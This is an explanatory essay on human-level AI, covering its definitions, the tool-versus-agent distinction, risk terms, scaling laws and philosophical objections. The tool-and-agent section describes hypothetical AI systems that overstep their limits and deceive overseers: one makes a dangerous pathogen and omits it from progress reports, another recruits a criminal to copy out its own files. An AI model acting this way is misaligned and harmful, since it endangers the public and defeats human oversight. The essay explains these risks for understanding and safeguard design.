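# Human-level artificial intelligence: the claim that it can be reached and the warnings researchers have issued

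## What is claimed, what is warned of, and the difference between a tool and an agent

Human-level artificial intelligence is AI that does about as well as a human across the range of mental work, such as reading, reasoning, planning, learning a new job and dealing with other people. It is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Although there is no agreed test for it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies are trying to build it. Since 1951, some researchers have warned about what might follow if anyone succeeds.

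Public discussion tends to merge three claims: that human-level AI is possible, that it is near or already here, and that it would be dangerous. Anyone who thinks it is near must also think it is possible, but otherwise a person can accept one claim and reject the others. A philosopher may grant that a machine could match a human mind and still expect no such machine for centuries. Someone else may think it has already arrived and regard it as useful office software. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a system well short of general intelligence could pose serious risks in cyberattacks, biological research or persuasion.

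The claim that human-level AI is near can refer to several different dates. Sarma and colleagues at the research organisation RAND distinguish the date when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, from the date when people use it widely and the date when it visibly changes the economy. A computer scientist who forecasts AGI by 2030 and an economist who forecasts no major effect on labour before 2045 may therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains trailed the adoption of electricity by two to four decades, though software spreads faster than wiring. Forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of target. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Those forecasts are now old, but the gap between them is a reason to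 be cautious about any single date.

### What "human-level" leaves open

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in 1997. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's paper, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Google (2025) gives a typical short definition of AGI today as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". This definition does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what equipment.

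People differ in schooling, culture and talent, so "a human" is not a fixed standard. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, propose testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education and reporting what share of them a system outperforms. *Levels of AGI*, an earlier scale from the same company that its lead author summarised in Morris (2024), uses skilled adults instead. It rates a system "competent" if it reaches their 50th percentile, "expert" at the 90th, "virtuoso" at the 99th and "superhuman" when it outperforms everyone. Other writers set the standard at the top of a profession. One survey of AI experts defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. A system could meet the first of these standards years before it meets the last.

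The choice of tasks matters as much. Most definitions leave out physical work. The definition in OpenAI's charter is based on economically valuable work, while Burnell and colleagues list ten mental faculties, from perception and memory to social cognition, and expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some things most people can do. Existing AI is uneven in this way. It is excellent at some hard tasks and poor at some easy ones, so its average over many tasks can look human even though its mix of abilities does not.

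A person with a calculator is better at arithmetic but hardly more intelligent, and it is also hard to say whether a language model is more intelligent when it can run code or search the web. If a test of historical knowledge lets the system look up the answers, it measures searching rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues would at least give the human participants the same tools.

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, concludes from difficulties of this kind that "human-level" is a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. He notes that humans are not general in any formal sense either, since they fail at large-scale arithmetic that machines do easily. This seems right about the bare phrase, but his own remedy can make it precise: state the tasks, the measure of success and the resources allowed. "Beats nine in ten adults with a secondary education on these tests, with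 both sides allowed a web browser" can be true or false, though it describes only performance. Morris and her co-authors also rate systems by what they can do, not how they do it, so a machine could reach every level on their scale without being conscious.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Writers do not always distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) use "AGI" for AI superior to humans in virtually all mental capacities, and acknowledge that others would call this superintelligence. People who disagree about how dangerous AGI would be may therefore be talking about different systems.

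### Tool and agent: the case of a pathogen

A tool, in this debate, is a system that does only what a person directs it to do, so the person chooses the ends. An agent picks and carries out its own steps toward a goal over time, with little direction. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition of "agent" in the research literature. Among the companies that sell agents, OpenAI emphasises that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises that a language model directs its own process and use of software.

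A hypothetical case shows why the distinction matters. A man who wants to start an epidemic doesn't know enough biology, so he asks an AI system to design a pathogen and explain how to make it. The system answers, and he makes and releases the pathogen himself.

In another version of the story, a research institute tells an AI system to speed up the development of a vaccine, and gives it a budget, access to the laboratory's equipment and permission to place orders. Trials would go faster with a more contagious strain. The system designs one, has it made, and leaves it out of the progress reports because the staff would stop the work. Nobody at the institute asked for or wanted a dangerous virus.

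The pathogen could be the same in both stories, but they differ first in who chose the goal. In the first, a man chose mass death and the AI supplied the means. In the second, the institute chose a good goal, and the harmful step came from how the system pursued it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts risks in much the same way, by whether the user or the AI is the adversary. The AI counts as the adversary if it knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend, even without spite, and the paper defines "knowingly" very broadly. If the system had no information that the strain was dangerous, the outcome would be classed as a mistake, like that of an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line it did not know was due for maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, deals with mistakes fairly well.

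Safeguards and laws also work differently in the two stories. To stop the man, a developer can train the system to refuse such requests, watch for people who make them, give only vetted users access to the riskiest abilities, and guard the model's files against theft. A legislature can threaten him with prison. Almost none of this would help in the second story, where the institute is a vetted user, its request was innocent, and nobody stole anything. It would have helped to restrict the system itself, by requiring a human signature on its orders and an independent check on its actions. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and suggest that developers treat the AI as an untrusted insider. A law could require the institute to take such precautions, but the threat of prison would not deter the system.

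Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that a remedy for one danger would leave the other no worse. The man in the first story has little use for an AI unless it reliably does what he wants. They argue that many current techniques for making AI follow human intentions plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think the trade-off can be avoided.

The last difference is in how the risk changes as the system gets smarter. A more capable tool lets its user do more. The man could do more damage, and people with less training could do what he did. But someone still has to want the harm, and defenders get better tools too. With an agent, greater intelligence also weakens the safeguard. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens, so they plan to use AI to help oversee AI. A clever enough system could write a progress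 report in which the institute's staff would find nothing wrong. People who worry mainly about agents consider this the central problem, and some of them add that almost any goal would give such a system a reason to gain power.

Real cases need not fall neatly on one side. Shah and colleagues imagine an AI system that recruits a criminal to help it copy its own files out of the company. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) raises the reverse possibility that people might deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a highly agentic system.

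### Agency by degrees

Most systems in use are neither pure tools nor pure agents. Morris and her seven co-authors, in the framework they first circulated in 2023, set out a scale of autonomy that runs from one to the other:

| Level | Role of the AI | Division of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | A human does everything |
| 1 | Tool | A human fully controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it |
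| 2 | Consultant | The AI does substantial work, but only when a human calls on it |
| 3 | Collaborator | Human and AI work as equals and settle goals and tasks together |
| 4 | Expert | The AI leads; a human gives guidance and feedback or does parts of the task |
| 5 | Agent | The AI is fully autonomous |

The man with the pathogen is working at level 1 or 2, and the institute has let its system run at level 4 or 5. The scale reserves "agent" for its top level, which is stricter than everyday usage, and Lassiter and Bent note that most products called agents are not fully autonomous. The scale also gives example risks, which differ in kind from level to level. At level 1 people may rely on a writing aid until their own writing gets worse, at level 3 they may grow attached to an artificial companion, and at level 4 large numbers may lose their jobs.

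Morris stresses that a system's capability does not determine its level of autonomy. A better system makes higher levels available, but people still choose how to use it, and the same model could serve as a consultant in one office and run unattended in another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* likewise treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. If that is correct, a society could have very intelligent AI and keep it near the bottom of the table. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) warns that the more autonomous a system is, "the more we cede human control".

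According to *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026), however, the levels in the table describe what people allow a system to do, not how far it would direct itself. A system might finish very long tasks on instruction but never start anything unasked, which would make it highly capable but barely an agent. The opposite case, a system that tends to act on its own account, is troubling because its owners could label it a consultant without changing how it behaves. One of the main disputes is whether a very capable AI would stay at the level people assign to it.

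### The names of the dangers

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause, as in the first pathogen story. Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, requiring that the user also act against the developer's wishes. Under their definition, a government that built an AI to attack its neighbours would not be misusing it, so the broader definition is more useful for debating what people might do with powerful tools.

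Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users want. It can be harmless. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a place instead of to the coin, and nobody could have told the difference during training. The institute's vaccine system has the same general type of fault, with far more at stake.

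Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against what people want and people cannot correct or stop them. A system's misalignment is not enough to produce it. According to Bengio and colleagues, it also depends on what the system is connected to, the channels through which it can act, and the permissions it holds. They reserve the term for cases where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly, and in February 2026 they judged that the systems of the time posed no immediate risk of it. Loss of control need not mean extinction, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts the same definition, allows for outcomes in which humanity survives but no longer matters much.

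P(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so two figures may not measure the same thing. Estimates range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent to the view of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of present-day AI methods, that doom is much less likely than nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, has said 10 to 20 percent but calls all such numbers wild guesses. The figures are best read as reports of how worried people are.

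### The positions

Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that their beliefs clustered around two views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. Thirty-seven percent agreed that future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own, while 51 percent agreed that drives toward self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems. Those who expected tools also tended to think that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI. The clusters are tendencies more than distinct camps, since Field counted correlations as low as 0.25 as links between beliefs. Only about a tenth of the people he approached replied. Many respondents held a mixture of views. Forty-three percent thought that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77 percent thought that technical researchers should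 be concerned about them, so at least roughly a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

Some researchers hold that nothing in human intelligence puts it beyond a machine, while others think machines cannot reach human-level intelligence, or cannot reach it with present methods. Some people fear what others will do with AI as a very powerful tool, and some fear AI as an agent more intelligent than the people in charge of it. Many fear both, and some think both dangers are smaller than the warnings suggest.

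## The view that a machine can be as intelligent as a human

Most arguments that a machine can match a human mind go back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), a paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. It opens with the question "Can machines think?" Turing argued that if the answer depended on what people ordinarily mean by "machine" and "think", an opinion poll could settle it, which he found absurd. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and replaced it with a game.

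### Turing's game and the universal machine

In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and the question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Later in the paper, the machine competes against a man, which is closer to what people now call the Turing test.

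Typing hides voices and faces, which Turing thought irrelevant to intelligence, but allows questions on almost any subject. His sample questions include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The imagined player pauses for thirty seconds over the sum and answers 105,621, which is wrong by 100. Turing explained later in the paper that a machine that played well would make such mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would reveal that it was a machine.

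Turing's test can show that a machine is intelligent but not that it isn't, since a machine might fail because it thinks in a way quite unlike a person. Turing considered this a very strong objection, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could pass. He argued that judging a machine by its behaviour is reasonable because people already judge each other that way. Nobody can inspect another person's mind, so an examiner finds out whether a student understands a poem by asking questions about it.

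Turing believed that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes) would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. This was a fairly modest forecast, since a machine could do that and still be far from human level across the range of mental work. In 1951 he made a bolder prediction, that machines would outstrip people.

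The paper's main technical argument is that a digital computer with enough memory and speed can mimic any discrete-state machine. Turing called such computers universal. He defined a discrete-state machine as one that jumps between definite states, so that a table can list which state follows from each state and input. His example was a wheel with three positions, a lever that stops it and a lamp that lights in one position. Anyone with the table can predict what the wheel will do, and so can a digital computer that holds the table in its memory.

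It follows that if any discrete-state machine could play the imitation game well, an ordinary computer with enough memory and speed and the right program could too. Universality does not show that the right program exists, however. Turing also granted that the nervous system is not a discrete-state machine, since a small error in the size of a nerve impulse can make a large difference to what follows. He answered that a computer only has to give the right sort of reply. An analogue calculating machine asked for the value of pi might give 3.13 one time and 3.15 another, and a computer could imitate it by choosing among such values at random with suitable probabilities. This seems enough for the game, provided that nothing in human conversation depends on the brain working to unlimited precision.

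### The child machine

The remaining task was to write the program. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and estimated that sixty people might finish it in fifty years if they discarded nothing. He suggested writing a program for a child's mind instead, and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

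Turing proposed that an experimenter build one child machine, see how well it learned, change it and try again. He compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection, and expected it to go faster because a person who finds a weakness can often trace its cause. The teacher would train the machine partly through rewards and punishments, making it less likely to repeat whatever came just before a punishment. But the number of rewards and punishments limits how much information they can convey, so the teacher would also need a richer channel, such as instructions in a language.

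Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what went on inside it. He had taught one simple child machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and he spent much of the paper answering objections.

### Chalmers's argument from the brain

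The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied a positive argument. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and for the purposes of the argument he judged intelligence entirely by behaviour. Lightly reworded, it runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate this machine.
3. If people emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
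4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be human-level AI before long.

Emulating the brain means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour. "Before long" means within centuries. Chalmers used the term "defeaters" for things that might prevent it by stopping people from using a capacity they have, such as a nuclear war, a ban or lack of interest. He did not count the task proving too difficult as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

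Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways. The heart and the liver are machines in this sense, and biology gives no obvious reason to think the brain is different. The premise that the brain is a machine assumes that nothing nonphysical influences human behaviour, or at least nothing that engineers could not reproduce. It does not require the brain to be a digital computer or to follow rules. Chalmers has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical, but he saw little evidence for such a nonphysical influence on behaviour. He still thought that appealing to one was perhaps the most important remaining way to resist the argument, and he did not consider the matter entirely settled.

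Chalmers gave two reasons for the premise that people will be able to emulate a brain before long. Physical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes, and science keeps getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no apparent limit. This looks like the weakest premise, because of the words "before long". A simulation of every particle in a brain could be possible in principle but never practical. A less detailed simulation would require researchers to find out how much detail matters, measure a brain at that level, and run the result. Chalmers thought that most neuroscientists found the inventor Ray Kurzweil's timetable for brain emulation overoptimistic. Without the time limit, the premise is much safer, but the argument then shows only that human-level AI is possible at some point.

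If intelligence is measured by behaviour, a successful emulation would be human-level AI almost by definition, because a copy that responds as a person would can also reason and plan about as well as a person. This does not settle whether the copy would understand anything or be conscious. Chalmers argued elsewhere that it would, and several philosophers disagree.

Chalmers's conclusion is in one way easier to defend than Turing's, because it does not depend on digital computers. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no computer program can reproduce. Chalmers replied that even if Penrose is right, engineers might build an artificial system that uses the same processes, and that system would still be a machine.

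### The argument from evolution

Chalmers's other argument is based on evolution and does not require copying a brain. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight. People have both, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster. Chalmers suggested adding that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously", which makes clear that anyone who accepts the ordinary biological account of human origins already accepts the argument's starting point.

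The doubtful step in the argument is the inference from what evolution did to what people can do. It assumes that human foresight can make up for having far less time and far fewer trials than evolution had. Chalmers acknowledged that evolution might have needed a history too complex to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. Luck is particularly hard to rule out because any creature able to ask how likely intelligence was to evolve lives on a planet where it did, even if that happened on only one planet in a trillion. The human case therefore proves that unguided physical processes can produce intelligence, but it is poor evidence that they do so easily.

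Neither argument gives a method for building such a machine. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms and that nobody had come close to finding them. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half. The only route he doubted was direct programming, in which people write the whole intelligence by hand. He left open brain emulation, artificial evolution and machine learning, but warned that researchers had been too optimistic about every method they had tried.

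### Learning that improves with scale

The engineering argument is that machine learning has since provided the method. Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of modern AI's techniques for different abilities harness intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a program to predict a very large body of data.

A language model learns mostly from text, which is split into tokens (words and pieces of words). The model starts with random values for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. It receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Engineers call the stage that repeats this over an enormous quantity of text pretraining.

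Researchers measure a model's remaining error as its loss. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains loss through surprisal, which is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually appeared. The surprisal is 1 bit if *p* was one half, 3 bits if it was one eighth, and zero if the model was certain and right. The loss is the average surprisal over all the tokens. It is also the average number of bits per token needed to store the text exactly, using a code based on the model's predictions, so a better predictor is a better compressor. Perplexity, which often appears in place of loss, is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A loss of 2 bits is therefore a perplexity of 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

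In 2020 Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They found, as the podcast CoRecursive notes, that the loss on text outside the training data falls as a power law in computing power, in the amount of data and in the number of parameters. For computing power the law has this form:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)ᵏ

C is the amount of computation used in training, and L(C) is the resulting loss. The constant C₀ is the amount of computation at which the loss would equal 1. The exponent k is a small positive number that determines how steeply the loss falls as C increases. Researchers estimate C₀ and k by training a series of smaller models and fitting a curve to the results. They can then forecast a large model's loss before training it, as long as its size and its data grow enough to make use of the extra computation.

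For example, if k is 0.05 and a model has a loss of 2 bits, ten times as much computation multiplies the loss by 10 to the power −0.05, or about 0.89, which lowers it to 1.78 bits. The probability that the model typically gives to the right token rises from 25 to 29 percent. Another tenfold increase lowers the loss to 1.59 bits, and halving it from 2 bits to 1 takes about a million times the original computation. The gains are regular, but each one requires ten times as much computation as the one before. They cannot continue forever, because no reader could predict every word of a text. Fuller versions of the law add a constant for the part of the loss that no model can remove.

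A scaling law describes one training method, and engineers keep finding better methods. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines 13 models that OpenAI tested on its own computer code. The loss, on OpenAI's scale, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Steady growth in computing power with an unchanged method would have produced smaller and smaller yearly falls. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a blog post whose author doubts this. If the acceleration is real, people who extrapolated the old trend were too cautious.

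### From prediction to intelligence

A program can be good at compression without being intelligent. The software that makes zip files, for example, compresses text by finding repeated strings of characters. The argument is therefore incomplete without a reason to think that very good prediction does involve intelligence.

Its supporters argue that past a certain point a model can improve only by capturing the structure of whatever produced the text. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* attributes this view to the team that built that model. A model that has seen Turing's sum of 34,957 and 70,764 in its training data can repeat the answer, but it can reliably predict the digits of sums it has never seen only if it has some procedure that amounts to addition. Supporters say the same of a proof, a medical history or a quarrel in a novel, where the next line depends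 on logic, disease or what the characters want. Since people write about nearly everything they think about, a good enough predictor of their writing would need most of the abilities they used to write it.

This seems plausible, and it helps explain why the loss is such a poor measure of those abilities. Most tokens are easy to predict, and the ones that require real thought are rare. Suppose one token in ten thousand is the answer to a hard sum, and a model learns to add, cutting its loss on each answer from 10 bits to almost nothing. Its average loss falls by only a thousandth of a bit. It would be hard to tell from the loss alone whether the model had learned addition or had become slightly better at placing commas. Weights & Biases likewise reports that small improvements in loss can bring disproportionately large changes in what a model does.

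Pretraining is also only the first stage. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from rewards to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants. The two stages together look rather like the education that Turing proposed, with a rich channel of information for most of the learning and rewards for the rest. Figures that Anthropic published with Kaplan's article, and that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports, show how much the loss leaves out. They compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability:

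| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 scores far higher on the index. GPT-4.5 is the best predictor of the four models but ranks third on the index. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from the later stages of training. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among models whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity still rises about half as fast as the capability of the best models.

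None of this undermines the view that machines can reach human level, and if anything it gives engineers another way to get there. But nobody can predict from a scaling law when human-level AI will arrive, because no point on the curve marks human level. The blog also quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.91 with GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but it bases this on the record of earlier models, since the formula predicts only the loss.

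## The view that machines cannot get there, or not by present methods

Some critics think that no program could ever match a human mind. A falling loss does not answer their objections, which apply to every computer, present or future. Other critics expect human-level AI to arrive someday but doubt that scaling up present methods will produce it. About three quarters of respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence shared that doubt. An objection of the first kind, if sound, could make some of the warnings pointless, while one of the second kind would only allow more time to act on them.

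### The Gödel argument

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules so exact that a machine could check every step of a proof. If such a system is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its opposite, then there is a true statement of arithmetic that it cannot prove. Gödel showed how to construct such a statement, which is about numbers but amounts, in code, to "this statement has no proof in the system". If the system proved it, a contradiction would follow. So a consistent system has no proof of the statement, which makes the statement true.

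The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that minds are not machines. Whatever a computer can prove about arithmetic follows from some formal system. Lucas held that a person can construct Gödel's statement for that system and see that it is true, though the computer cannot prove it. Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994, and because of it he looks for physical processes in the brain that no program can reproduce.

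Lucas's argument depends on the claim that a person can "see" that the Gödel statement is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* the system is consistent, the statement is true, and a computer can prove that too. The person gets further only by knowing that the system is consistent. This may be easy for a small textbook system, but Lucas needs it for whatever system describes the person's own reasoning, so he has to assume that human reasoning is consistent and that people can know it is. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, so a mathematician who was a machine would be unable to prove theirs. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it.

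Penrose answered that mathematicians correct their mistakes, and that what matters is what they can establish in the long run. But machines can correct mistakes too. Turing had made the main point in 1950, when he replied that nobody had proved the human intellect free of such limits. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026), which applies Gödel's results to language models, grants that human mathematical reasoning has the same limit if it can be modelled as a finite formal system.

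Penrose treated mathematical insight as the clearest example of something computation cannot supply, but mathematics is now one of the things AI does best. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, an extension of an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the work produced 17.4 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The proof does not strictly refute the Gödel argument, because Lean is a formal system and there must be truths it cannot prove. But nobody has identified a theorem that people can prove and that Gödel's result prevents a computer from proving.

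### Skill, bodies and complex systems

In the 1960s, AI researchers wrote programs as explicit facts and rules. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued, most fully in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), that only beginners at a skill work that way, and that an expert driver or chess player simply sees what the situation calls for. He thought some features of a situation stand out as important because people have bodies, needs and habits, and live among others who share them. Anyone who tried to write this background down as a list of facts would need more facts to determine when each one was relevant, and then more facts for those.

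Dreyfus was largely right about the programs he was criticising. Attempts to write out common sense by hand never led to anything like general intelligence. He was less right about chess, where he had emphasised how badly the early programs played. He lost to one in 1967, and thirty years later IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of positions and had nothing like a master's intuition, so Dreyfus may have described human skill correctly and still been wrong about what it takes to match it.

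Neural networks are the best reply to Dreyfus, because they learn from examples what tends to matter instead of following rules that somebody wrote. By 1992 he accepted that networks escaped much of his criticism, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human needs and a human body. Language models have since picked up a great deal of everyday background knowledge without a body, which counts heavily against the strong version of his view. His view has held up better for physical skill.

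A newer objection rests on the mathematics of complex systems rather than on the body. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue that human-level AI is impossible even though the mind is entirely physical. They say that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being.

Landgrebe and Smith's central concept is ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking across all cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process, a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Averaged over many players, wealth grows by 5 percent a round, since half of 1.5 plus half of 0.6 is 1.05. But a single player who keeps going will win and lose about equally often, and a win and a loss together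 multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a loss of about 5 percent a round. Nearly every player therefore loses money in the long run, even though the average grows. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life is non-ergodic in a much less orderly way, so the situations in which a model is used never come from the same distribution as its training data. In their view, low error in training therefore doesn't guarantee low error in use.

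That is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not show that something is impossible. People also learn from a limited past and face a future that differs from it, and they mostly manage. Landgrebe and Smith object that brain emulation would require the equations and the starting state of about 10²⁶ particles. This is a fair objection to simulating every particle, but Chalmers asked only for approximate patterns of behaviour. Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory of a non-ergodic system. That seems to undermine their objection, because a living person is also only one trajectory.

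Their best-known example of something AI cannot emulate was dialogue, with its shifting contexts and intentions, but this example has become less convincing. They reply that high test scores often come from questions that leaked into the training data. That does little to explain how a chatbot keeps up a long conversation that nobody has had before.

### The Chinese Room

John Searle argued in 1980 that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in slips of paper covered in Chinese characters, which he cannot read. The book tells him how to choose a reply from the shapes of the characters alone, and its rules are so good that his answers pass for those of a native speaker. He still understands no Chinese, and a computer running a program, he argued, does nothing more than he does in the room.

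The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the man, the book and the notes together understand Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book, do everything in his head and still not understand Chinese. His opponents then say that his head would contain a second understanding he was unaware of. The dispute has gone on for more than forty years. It relies on an intuition about a case that nobody can picture properly, since a rule book good enough for fluent conversation would be unimaginably long and working out one answer by hand might take lifetimes.

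Searle grants that the room's answers are perfect, and for the question of human-level AI this matters more than his denial that the room understands them. His argument therefore doesn't imply that a machine would fail any test, and nothing that AI did by late 2026 counts for or against it. Anyone who defines human-level AI by performance would have to say that the room has reached it, at least in conversation.

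In a 2014 essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Searle went further, writing that computers have no motives of their own and that people therefore need not fear an uprising of superintelligent machines. That conclusion follows only if a machine needs real motives to do harm. A chess program has no motives in Searle's sense, but it still takes its opponent's queen. The strain that the institute's AI system ordered would infect people whether or not the system understood the word "virus". Searle's argument is relevant to whether switching off a machine could wrong it, but most of the warnings are about what machines might do.

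### The intractability theorem

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical proof that nobody can find a program for human thought by learning from data. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so such a program could exist. But they claim that the resources needed to find it this way grow explosively as the situations get more complex. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable.

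In one thought experiment, an engineer has ideal data and can draw as many examples as desired. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The engineer must find a program, no longer than some fixed length, that gives human-like responses slightly more often than chance. If 3 out of 1,000 possible responses to a situation are human-like, chance is 0.3 percent. The margin by which the program must beat chance may shrink as situations become more complex, but not too quickly.

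The proof uses an artificial puzzle. Someone is given strings of zeros and ones, each labelled 0 or 1, and promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to say which. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that no efficient method can do this, given a standard assumption about hard problems. Now suppose the engineer had an efficient learning method. Anyone could run it on the puzzle's data, test the resulting program on fresh examples, and tell from its accuracy whether the labels were predictable. That would solve the puzzle efficiently, so if the assumption holds, no such learning method exists.

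Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in this argument. The puzzle's data can follow any pattern that a fast process could generate, including the output of a code designed to resist analysis. Human behaviour is far more orderly. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, obeys the rules of chess. A method might therefore learn well from people but fail on the puzzle, in which case the contradiction does not arise.

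Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection for training image recognition. Every step still holds, so the proof now shows that no machine can learn to classify the photographs, which neural networks had been doing since 2012. It would also rule out learning to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The proof does establish that no method can learn every pattern, but this was already well known. A network whose structure suits natural images does well on them, and some other structure may suit human behaviour.

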